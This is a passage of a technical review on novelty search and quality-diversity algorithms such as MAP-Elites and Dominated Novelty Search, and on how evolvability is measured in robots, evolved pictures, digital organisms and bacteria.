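Novelty alone beat ES in only two games and did worse in nine. Averaging novelty with reward beat ES in all five games where ES had stalled early, but lost in six of the other seven. The adaptive version beat ES in eight games, tied in two and lost in two.

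The submarine game Seaquest shows the effect most clearly. ES learned to dive to the bottom and shoot fish without surfacing for air, which earned a median of 960 points. NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs but scored only 1,044.5, and NSR-ES scored 2,329.7. NSRA-ES stayed at 960 because its novelty weight could change by only 0.05 every 50 generations, and so could reach at most 0.2 over 200 generations. When Conti and colleagues allowed a change every ten generations, NSRA-ES matched NSR-ES.

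### Were these policies more evolvable?

Conti and colleagues measured reward and where the robots went, but not evolvability. Their humanoid runs did produce the data needed to measure it. A run makes 6 million perturbed copies in 600 generations, and the spread of their final positions around each central policy is a measure of individual evolvability.

There are reasons to doubt that NS-ES raises evolvability as ordinary novelty search may do. Its score averages novelty over a policy's offspring, so it rewards them for being far from the archive but not from each other. Suppose behaviour is a position on a line, k = 1 and the archive holds a single behaviour at 0. One policy's offspring all stop at 10, while another's stop half at 10 and half at −10. Both policies have an average novelty of 10, so NS-ES scores them equally. Evolvability ES would give the first a variance of 0 and the second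 a variance of 100.

In ordinary novelty search, siblings that crowd together lower one another's scores, but copies in NS-ES do not, because they are not part of the reference set. Lineages in NS-ES also barely compete, because the three or five central policies stay for the whole run. An unevolvable policy receives fewer updates but never dies out. The usual argument for novelty search, that evolvable lineages leave more descendants than others, therefore applies only weakly to NS-ES.

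### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search gives lineages more room to compete. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described in these steps:

1. Choose a measure of performance and a few features of behaviour, and divide the space of features into cells.
2. Create random policies, run them, and keep the best one in each cell.
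3. Pick a filled cell at random and mutate its policy.
4. Run the offspring and find its performance and its cell.
5. Store the offspring if the cell is empty or if it outperforms the occupant, which it then replaces.
6. Return to step 3.

The occupants are the elites. Competition is local because a policy competes only with others that behave similarly. Lehman and Stanley's earlier method, novelty search with local competition, had the same aim. Mouret and Clune recall its rationale, that judging bacteria and bears on speed alone would not find the fastest of each.

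Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small networks that had to recognise patterns on an artificial retina, using a 512 × 512 grid whose dimensions were connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites significantly beat ordinary reward-driven evolution, novelty search with local competition and random sampling on the best network found and on how much of the grid it filled.

They also traced where the elites came from. Most had parents in nearby cells, but some good ones had parents a moderate distance away. The four complete lineages they followed crossed many regions of the map, so a lineage could reach a good solution in one region by first improving in another.

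### Why a lineage gains by invading many cells

MAP-Elites picks parents evenly from the filled cells, so a lineage's share of the offspring equals its share of the cells. Suppose two lineages start with one cell each in a large, otherwise empty map, and each filled cell has one offspring per round. The first lineage's offspring land in an empty cell 50% of the time and the second's 10%. After ten rounds, the first lineage holds about 58 cells on average and the second between two and three, so the first supplies about 96% of the parents.

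Mengistu and colleagues describe the same effect in searches with many objectives, where lineages that do well on one objective keep taking over other objectives. This goal-switching favours lineages with varied offspring. Lehman and colleagues therefore count MAP-Elites as divergent selection alongside novelty search, and add that these algorithms keep many lineages alive long enough to distinguish the evolvable ones.

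The example repeats the argument about founding niches and has the same limit. Once the map is full, an offspring gains a place only by outperforming an elite, so selection favours lineages whose offspring are both varied and good. As the elites approach the best possible performance in their cells, replacements become rare and this pressure fades.

Some evidence suggests this happens. *Supplemental Figures for "Enhancing Divergent Search through Extinction Events"* (Lehman and Miikkulainen, 2015) plots the evolvability of maze robots under a related search that also fills a grid of behaviours. Without extinctions, average evolvability peaked and then declined as the population filled more of the grid. With periodic extinctions that spared only ten cells, evolvability resisted the decline.

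### MAP-Elites and novelty search compared

Mouret and Clune criticise novelty search for cycling. The population moves to an empty region, fills it, moves on and later returns, which makes the selection pressure hard to predict. MAP-Elites avoids this because an elite's place depends only on its performance within its cell. It also needs no nearest-neighbour search, since it looks up only the occupant of one cell.

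But Doncieux and colleagues credit this constant movement with keeping policies evolvable after novelty search has covered the whole space. If they are right, MAP-Elites removes an important source of selection pressure for evolvability along with the cycling. A policy that performs best in its cell can stay there for the rest of the run even if all its offspring are copies of it, much as a policy stuck in a dead end can persist under reward-driven search. The remaining pressure comes from the advantage a policy's relatives gain by taking other cells.

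Fragile tasks such as walking may favour MAP-Elites instead if, as Doncieux and colleagues suggested, its elites persist long enough to produce a working mutant. They must persist for many rounds, however, because each elite reproduces slowly. With 1,000 filled cells and 200 offspring per round, an elite has one offspring every five rounds on average. If one mutant in ten can walk, an elite needs about 50 rounds to produce one that does. A parent in a novelty-search population of 100, with 200 offspring per generation, would have ten offspring in five generations.

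Staying in the archive gives a fragile policy more chances to produce working offspring, but it does not itself select for evolvability. An elite whose offspring nearly all fall over stays in its cell as long as one whose offspring mostly walk, although only the second is likely to spread to other cells.

MAP-Elites does have an advantage in population evolvability, since it keeps different kinds of policy by design. *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) compares it with two objective-based searches, one of which also rewards diversity. The paper moved populations of modular robots between two environments and found that varied bodies mattered more as the environment became more complex. Like the other transfers of whole populations, this tests both the variety already in a collection and the variety its members can produce.

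### Soft robots

Ferigo, Soros and colleagues (2022), in *On the Entanglement between Evolvability and Fitness*, measured evolvability under MAP-Elites and a simple evolution strategy. They evolved simulated soft robots, flat bodies made of squares that swell and shrink rhythmically, to cross hilly ground as fast as possible. Some runs evolved only the controller of a fixed ten-square body, and others evolved the body too. In each case the genome either specified every square separately or described all of them with a few smooth curves. They ran each of the four resulting encodings ten times with each algorithm, for 25,000 evaluations per run.

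They defined evolvability by reward, as the average performance of a robot's offspring minus the robot's own. For example, a robot that moves at 5 metres per second and whose offspring average 4 has an evolvability of −1. They then placed the best robots on a 10 × 10 grid and drew one map of performance and another of evolvability for each combination.

The performance maps looked alike when the encoding was the same, while the evolvability maps looked alike when the algorithm was the same. Ferigo and colleagues conclude that evolvability depends on the algorithm, not only on the encoding or the task. The study used only one task, so its evidence concerns the encoding, not the task. It also compared the maps by eye, without a statistical test.

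The method of assigning offspring to parents may explain much of the pattern. In the evolution strategy, 19 offspring come from the average of the five best robots, and all 19 count as offspring of each of the five. If the offspring score 4 on average, a parent that scores 5 has an evolvability of −1 and a parent that scores 6 has an evolvability of −2, although their offspring are the same. In MAP-Elites, each offspring has one parent. The two algorithms would therefore probably have produced different maps even if mutation affected their robots in the same way.

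The measure also penalises fast robots, which mostly had negative evolvability because they are hard to improve on. Positive values appeared only when the body evolved as well. Ferigo and colleagues attribute them to robots that reproduced a few times, happened to have good offspring and were never replaced. Their method loses the record of any robot that a faster one replaces, so it may miss some of the most evolvable ancestors.

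The study leaves novelty search for future work, so it supports the idea that selection shapes evolvability but not the claim that selecting for novelty works best. Preliminary attempts to select for evolvability, measured this way, were not promising.

### Dominated Novelty Search

A fixed grid needs bounds chosen in advance, wastes cells that no policy can reach, and becomes impractical with many features. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the grid with a version of the novelty score that counts only policies with a higher reward as neighbours. A policy's score is its mean distance to the k nearest of these neighbours, and the policy with the highest reward gets an infinite score. The search keeps the highest-scoring policies up to a fixed number.

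The four maze robots from the first worked example show the difference. Reward is closeness to the goal, and k = 2.

| Robot | Distance to goal | Novelty score | Dominated novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.41 | 1.21 | Infinite |
| C | 2.00 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| D | 4.47 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

Dominated Novelty Search ranks B first, because nothing beats it, and D second, because everything that beats it is far away.

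Adding D's offspring, E at (6,2) and F at (7,1), cuts D's score under novelty search to 1. Under the new rule, E, the closest of the three to the goal, scores 4.56, while D's score falls to 2.50 and F scores 1.21. Worse neighbours never lower a policy's score, so selection doesn't push the best policy in a region to move away. This makes the method closer to MAP-Elites than to novelty search, despite its name.

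Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared it with MAP-Elites and two methods that avoid a fixed grid, with ten runs each. The tasks were a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot with and without obstacles, and a maze. They measured the QD-score and coverage (the share of cells that contain a policy).

Their method beat both gridless methods on all three walking tasks. It beat MAP-Elites on the walker and on the obstacle course (p < 0.001) and roughly tied with it on open ground, where the grid fits the reachable positions well. In the maze, they described behaviour by up to 30 points along the robot's path, a space of up to 60 dimensions. Their method beat MAP-Elites at every number of points and significantly beat the gridless methods at all but two settings.

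Some of the p-values are too small for the number of runs, as in the maze and arm experiments of Doncieux and colleagues. The p-values for comparisons with the gridless methods are below 10⁻⁹, but ten runs per method cannot give a p-value below about 10⁻⁵ on one task. The advantage still looks consistent.

Neither coverage nor QD-score measures evolvability. Both describe the policies that a search has stored, not what would happen if somebody mutated them.

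### Which offspring last

Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *From Admission to Retention*, recorded whether each offspring entered the archive and whether it was still there 1,000 generations later. They ran Dominated Novelty Search on a jointed arm, a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker, with 256 offspring per generation for 10,000 generations. The archive held 256, 1,024 or 4,096 policies.

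They tested whether any of 12 properties of a parent predicted these outcomes. One was lineage depth, the number of reproductive steps between a policy and its founder at the start of the run. They scored each property by the probability that a parent whose offspring succeeded had a higher value than a parent whose offspring failed. A property with no predictive value scores 0.5.

In all three tasks, with 1,024 places in the archive, parents from shallow lineages were more likely to have offspring that entered it, while parents from deep lineages were more likely to have offspring that lasted. On the four-legged robot, the probability for lasting offspring rose from about 0.60 with 256 places to 0.70 with 4,096.

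Of the two outcomes, admission is closer to evolvability, because an offspring enters the archive by being different from better policies or better than similar ones. A parent's record of surviving offspring predicted whether its next offspring would enter, with probabilities of 0.67 on the arm, 0.58 on the four-legged robot and 0.56 on the walker. Some parents are therefore consistently better than others at producing successful offspring, but only slightly better on the four-legged robot and the walker. Admission also depends on the rest of the archive, so the same parent with the same offspring would look worse later in the run.

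Retention is a weaker proxy for evolvability. An offspring lasts if few better policies turn up near it, whatever its own offspring do. Lineage depth is somewhat related to evolvability, since every policy in a deep lineage was good enough to survive and reproduce. But a lineage of a hundred policies that stayed in one small region of behaviour space is as deep as a lineage of a hundred that crossed the whole space.

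Admission rates help with the question of fragile tasks. About 13% of offspring entered the archive on the arm, 10% on the four-legged robot and 4% on the walker. In a full archive, each newcomer displaces one policy, so the average policy has about 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 offspring on the walker before it is replaced, compared with about eight on the arm. Policies therefore get more attempts in the task where success is rarer, which must be true for the persistence argument to hold. These rates don't separate offspring that fell over from those that walked but not well enough.

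Calamita and colleagues then tried using the predictors to choose parents unevenly, but none of the biases helped. On the four-legged robot with 1,024 places, even sampling gave a QD-score of 3.156 million. Favouring deep lineages gave 3.130 million and favouring shallow ones gave 3.125 million, and both differences from even sampling were within the variation between runs. Favouring parents with high rewards made no difference when the best parent was about seven times as likely to reproduce as the worst. When it was about 22,000 times as likely, the QD-score fell by 44% with 1,024 places and by 64% with 4,096.

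In a further test they also gave weight to each policy's distance from a record of past behaviours, similar to the archive in novelty search. The QD-score fell as this weight increased. The search kept 96% to 99% of its original score at a weight of 0.25, and 61% to 79% at a weight of 1. If selecting for new behaviour does build evolvability, the benefit was not enough to prevent this fall. But they did not measure the variety of the offspring, so the search may have become more evolvable while storing worse policies.

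### Search with gradients and language models

Quality-diversity research has also been moving away from random mutation. *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023) notes that MAP-Elites with random mutation works best when there are few weights to search, because the mutations are undirected. *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) replaces random mutation with evolution-strategy updates.

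*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) goes further and drops offspring. Its algorithm improves a fixed set of solutions by gradient steps that raise quality and push similar solutions apart. Both the quality measure and the description of behaviour must be differentiable. Evolvability cannot spread because there are no mutants to select among, though researchers could still mutate the finished solutions and measure the result.

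Hedayatian and Nikolaidis list uses of quality-diversity search with large models, including safety testing and generating varied content. Using a language model to write the changes raises a different problem, because the variety of a parent's offspring then depends on the model and its instructions as well as on the parent. Measuring evolvability would mean generating many variants of each parent with the same model and instructions, and comparing parents selected for novelty with parents selected for reward. None of the studies described so far makes this comparison. *BONSAI* comes closest, but its estimate of evolvability reflects how good the offspring are, not how much they vary.

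## What changes in the evolved genomes and networks

A policy can score high on evolvability because its network is organised so that each mutation changes one aspect of its behaviour and leaves the rest working, or because its network is so sensitive that almost any mutation changes its behaviour drastically. Studies of novelty search have mostly reported how varied the offspring are, which does not distinguish between these two cases.

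Suppose two maze robots each have 100 offspring, and both sets stop in the same 20 cells in the same proportions. Robot W follows walls, and its mutations mostly change which wall it follows or how sharply it turns. Robot Z has no such skill, and its route depends on tiny differences between sensor readings, so any change to its weights sends it somewhere else. Reachability, uniformity and mean distance between offspring are equal for both robots, because they depend only on where the offspring stop.

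The difference between W and Z appears a generation later. If one of W's offspring stops close to a goal, most of its own offspring will still follow walls and stop nearby, so selection can improve on them. If one of Z's offspring gets equally close, its offspring will scatter again, so selection can't build on that progress. Smaller mutations should also help to tell the robots apart, since W's offspring would then bunch around W while Z's would keep scattering until the mutations became very small.

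### Evolvability relative to sensitivity

Gašperov and Đurasević propose a ratio that compares how far mutants land from one another with how far they land from their parent:

r = η / (LS + ε)

Here η is evolvability in their basic definition, the largest distance between any two mutants. LS is local sensitivity, the largest distance between the parent and any mutant, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The ratio is always below 2 because the distance between two mutants cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the parent, and neither of those distances is larger than LS.

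The table shows four parents that all stop at 0 on a line, with ε left out.

| Mutants stop at | Local sensitivity | Evolvability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −10 and 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 0 and 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 9 and 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The parent in the bottom row is one of the "dissimila", which may trap novelty search because their mutants look new but are all alike. Gašperov and Đurasević also point out that the search may pass over a policy with a high ratio and low sensitivity, because its mutants spread out in different directions but not far enough to look novel.

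Gašperov and Đurasević did not count the dissimila in their robot-arm walks, although they could have calculated the ratio from the behaviour of each parent and its 30 offspring. One such policy probably would not stall a search for long, because the mutant that becomes the next parent has a different genome and may have varied offspring. The search would get stuck only if dissimila kept leading to more dissimila.

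The ratio cannot distinguish an organised policy from a merely sensitive one. The top two parents in the table both score 2, although mutations move one parent's behaviour ten times as far as the other's. A more extreme case is robot Z in a corridor one unit long, where its offspring are equally likely to stop anywhere. Gašperov and Đurasević also define the ratio with average distances instead of the largest ones. With averages, Z scores 1.33 if it stops in the middle of the corridor and 0.67 if it stops at the end, though its offspring are spread the same way in both cases. A low ratio identifies mutants that all behave alike, but a high ratio is consistent with both W and Z.

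### Pictures bred without a goal

Telling W from Z means looking inside the network, which is hard for robots but easier when the network's whole behaviour is a picture. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred such pictures. *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012) describes the process. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site mutated them with NEAT, the algorithm behind the early maze experiments. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from. By May 2012 the site had over 8,000 published pictures, and its users had never shared a common goal.

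Each picture comes from a small network that takes a point's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the brightness there. The units apply various functions, including the bell-shaped Gaussian, which has the same value at x and −x. If a network passes x through a Gaussian unit early on, whatever it computes from that unit is the same on the left and the right. A later mutation that widens one eye of a face widens the other eye too.

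In an experiment first published in 2011, Woolley and Stanley used each of six Picbreeder pictures as a target for NEAT. The reward measured how closely a candidate matched the target in brightness and gradient at each pixel. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations. The table compares the successful runs with the original discoveries.

| Target | Successful runs | Generations, originally | Generations, as a target | Units and connections, originally | Units and connections, as a target |
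|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 6 and 5 | 19.5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 and 7 | 20.3 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 10 and 16 | 18 and 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | – | 9 and 12 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 23 and 57 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 25 and 75 | – |

The threshold for success was not high. Woolley equates it with an average error of 5.75%, but the dissertation's formula squares the error, which would allow about 14%.

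Woolley blames the objective, because a reward for looking like a skull would have eliminated the skull's ancestors, which looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A better way of comparing pictures would make this worse, since it would penalise those ancestors more reliably. The runs that did succeed did so through small changes, each of which made one part of the picture look more like the target and added a little structure. Woolley concludes that the resulting networks are brittle, piecewise constructions.

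Woolley and Stanley checked whether the reward was simply too poor to guide the search by giving NEAT the correct wiring for the simplest picture and letting it evolve only the five weights. Of 20 runs, 19 succeeded, which suggests the reward was adequate for that picture, but the check didn't cover harder ones.

A more serious problem is that the experiment's targets were pictures that Picbreeder visitors had already found. The skull was one of very many striking pictures they could have found, and they would probably not find it again if they started over. The failures are good evidence that selecting for resemblance to a target is a poor way to produce a complicated picture, but weaker evidence that searching without a goal is a better way to find any given thing.

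The size comparison is also flawed. NEAT had thousands of generations to enlarge the re-evolved networks. The simplest target was a random starting network from the first generation, so its small size didn't result from how people selected pictures. When the target was the skull, the failed runs that Woolley lists ended with 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original. Pursuing an objective therefore didn't always produce larger networks.

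### The same picture from different networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that draw the same picture almost perfectly. They used three Picbreeder originals, the skull, a butterfly and an apple, and made a copy of each by gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks:

1. Rebuild the evolved network as a standard layered network that computes exactly the same picture.
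2. Keep that architecture but replace the weights with random ones.
3. Train the weights for 100,000 steps to match the picture pixel by pixel.
4. Draw the output of every unit in both networks as a picture.

In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Separate units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network produces only 24 different internal patterns, and its other units pass these along. In the trained copy, the units form a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the two sides match only at the final output.

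Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle information that belongs together, such as the two halves of the face. It is entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which the network stores each regularity once and can change one feature without affecting the others.

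They then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture, which they call a weight sweep. In the evolved skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem around without affecting the rest. Sweeps of the trained copies usually distort the whole picture or change several features at once. For example, a sweep that changes the size of the trained apple also changes its stem.

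A weight sweep is a series of one-weight mutations, so these pictures illustrate W and Z. Counting distinct offspring would not favour the evolved skull, because a hundred incoherent distortions are as distinct from one another as a hundred faces with different mouths, and probably differ more pixel by pixel.

### How far the comparison holds

Kumar and colleagues considered the objection that the trained network might be well organised in some combination of its units, even if this isn't visible in any single unit. They checked with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's outputs vary most, and the result was only slightly tidier. They also moved groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't examine units one at a time. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways and the copy still broke up. The unusual mix of functions did not cause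 the disorder either, since networks made only of standard rectified linear units had it too.

The evidence is almost entirely visual. Kumar and colleagues chose which sweeps to print, aiming to show both kinds of network at their best and to keep the choice representative, and they released the full set. They have no score for how coherent a change is, so readers must judge by eye, and people favour symmetry and recognisable faces.

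The two networks also differ in several ways at once. The evolved one grew from a few units under human selection, while the other had its full size from the start and followed a single objective. The evolved network also has far fewer active connections, which could by itself make mutations less disruptive. Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to learn the skull on the original sparse wiring. Kumar and colleagues cite Woolley and Stanley's larger re-evolved networks as a hint that the objective matters more than the algorithm, but concede that NEAT's role is not well understood. They also say that training on many skulls instead of one might lead a network to unify its halves.

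In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) offers a reason why the patchwork may be the normal outcome. A deep network can fit the same data in many ways, training usually reaches a piecemeal solution first, and there is little pressure to unify it once predictions are good enough. If so, the contrast may be due less to novelty search than to stopping training at a good fit.

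People also selected the Picbreeder pictures, and people like symmetry. A novelty score for pictures wouldn't favour symmetry, so it would reward an irregular blob as much as a face if both were equally far from earlier pictures. Kumar and colleagues suggest that human users may have an intuitive sense of which pictures have potential, which novelty search lacks.

Results from the maze provide some evidence of a separate human contribution. Woolley tested a method in which a person chose interesting robots and novelty search supplied new variants of them. This method solved the maze faster than novelty search alone, and with smaller networks. Woolley also reports that novelty search tends to find smaller solutions than reward-driven search. However, a NEAT run that finishes sooner has had less time to add structure, and a small network is not necessarily well organised.

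### Digital organisms in changing environments

Biologists have separated organised mutation from frequent mutation more cleanly, though their experiments used neither novelty search nor policies. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, worked with Avida, a virtual world of computer programs that copy themselves and compete for space. Each program had a genome of 100 instructions. The world switched between two environments, each rewarding the logical tasks that the other penalised.

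After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common genome from each of 20 populations per condition and made every possible one-step and two-step mutant, over three million per genome. They counted how many of these mutants were perfectly adapted to the other environment.

| Environment | Median number of mutants suited to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Switches about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
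| Switches about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |
| Changes at random among 64 environments | 16 |

The mutation rate was the same throughout, so these differences come from where the genomes lie in the space of possible genomes. The lineages had settled near boundaries in that space, where a small change turns a program suited to one environment into one suited to the other.

This access to alternatives did not make the programs more fragile, since the number of suitable mutants had no significant correlation with the number unable to copy themselves. Low sensitivity to mutations can even speed up adaptation. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes bacteria that first built up mutations with no effect on a fluorescent protein. When selection then favoured green fluorescence instead of yellow, these populations evolved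 it faster than populations without those mutations.

Kumawat and colleagues also let mutation rates evolve. From the same starting rate, populations in an environment that switched every 30 generations evolved a rate about 125 times that of populations in a constant environment. The populations in the switching environment still had many mutants suited to the other environment.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers moved the evolved programs to a world with 127 new tasks. Programs that had evolved at a fixed mutation rate did about equally well there, whatever their history. Among programs whose rates had evolved, those from the switching environment learned a median of 42.3 tasks, compared with 30 for the ancestor. Giving the fixed-rate programs the evolved rates recreated the differences between histories, and giving the evolved-rate programs the ancestral rate removed them.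 The rearranged genomes therefore helped with environments the lineage had met before, while higher mutation rates helped with new ones. Swapping rates would also work for the walking robots whose mutation settings evolved.

It is unclear which of the Avida regimes novelty search resembles. Neglected regions of behaviour space become valuable again, and this recurrence should favour organised genomes, but the demands don't alternate regularly between two goals. In the randomly changing environment, mutation rates stayed high but the genomes did not gain a significant number of useful mutants. If novelty search is more like that environment, the evolvability it builds may be largely sensitivity.

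The researchers made the two environments conflict so strongly that no program could be a generalist and do well in both. A wall-following robot is a generalist, so the pressure to evolve specialists that switch easily may be weaker in a maze.

### A mutation-prone switch in bacteria

In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey selected bacteria for the ability to change. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which has one form that makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of its liquid, and another that makes no cellulose. Each lineage repeatedly had to switch from one form to the other by mutation within a few days. A lineage that failed died out, and a randomly chosen surviving lineage took its place. The researchers ran four groups of eight lineages.

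One of the four groups died out at the 48th switch. In two others, the surviving lineages had lost a DNA repair gene, and their mutation rates across the genome were about 300 and 350 times as high as before. The fourth group completed 80 switches with no rise in its general mutation rate. Its surviving lineage had a mutation-prone stretch in one regulatory gene, where the rate had risen about 10,000-fold.

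That stretch works as a switch because cells read a gene three letters at a time. An extra copy of a seven-letter sequence shifts everything after it and disables the gene, which turns on cellulose production. Losing the copy restores the gene, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Repeated sequences are easy to miscopy, so the more copies there are, the more often the switch flips. As these mutations became common, the share of lineages dying out at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

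The switch took many steps to evolve. The researchers found 548 mutations in 84 genes, and the gene had to become about 30 times as active before the repeat started to expand readily. Each step survived because it helped cells at the time, and its value for later switching was a side effect. The argument for novelty search relies on this kind of hitchhiking.

Whether lineages kept switching did not distinguish the general mutators from the lineage with the switch, but the mutations that accompanied the switches did. Switches caused by the repeat came with an additional mutation 21% of the time, compared with 6% for other switches, and some of those additional mutations were beneficial. Barnett and colleagues suggest that switching quickly leaves a lineage more time to adapt in other ways, without the harmful mutations that a high general mutation rate brings.

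A follow-up with smaller populations and daily switching made the advantage clearer. All 32 lineages started with one extra copy of the repeat. Every lineage that made its first switch by losing that copy failed to switch back in time and died out. The survivors had gained copies, and after ten switches they carried an average of eight extra copies and as many as 16.

The local switch evolved in only one group out of four, and Barnett and colleagues call their selection regime contrived. That regime is also more direct than novelty search, because a lineage survived only if it could switch on demand between the same two forms. Novelty search also eliminates lineages that stop producing new behaviour, but the behaviours it rewards keep changing. A policy could keep up through a few weights that select between working behaviours, much like the bacterial switch, or by mutating more everywhere,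 as two of the bacterial groups did.
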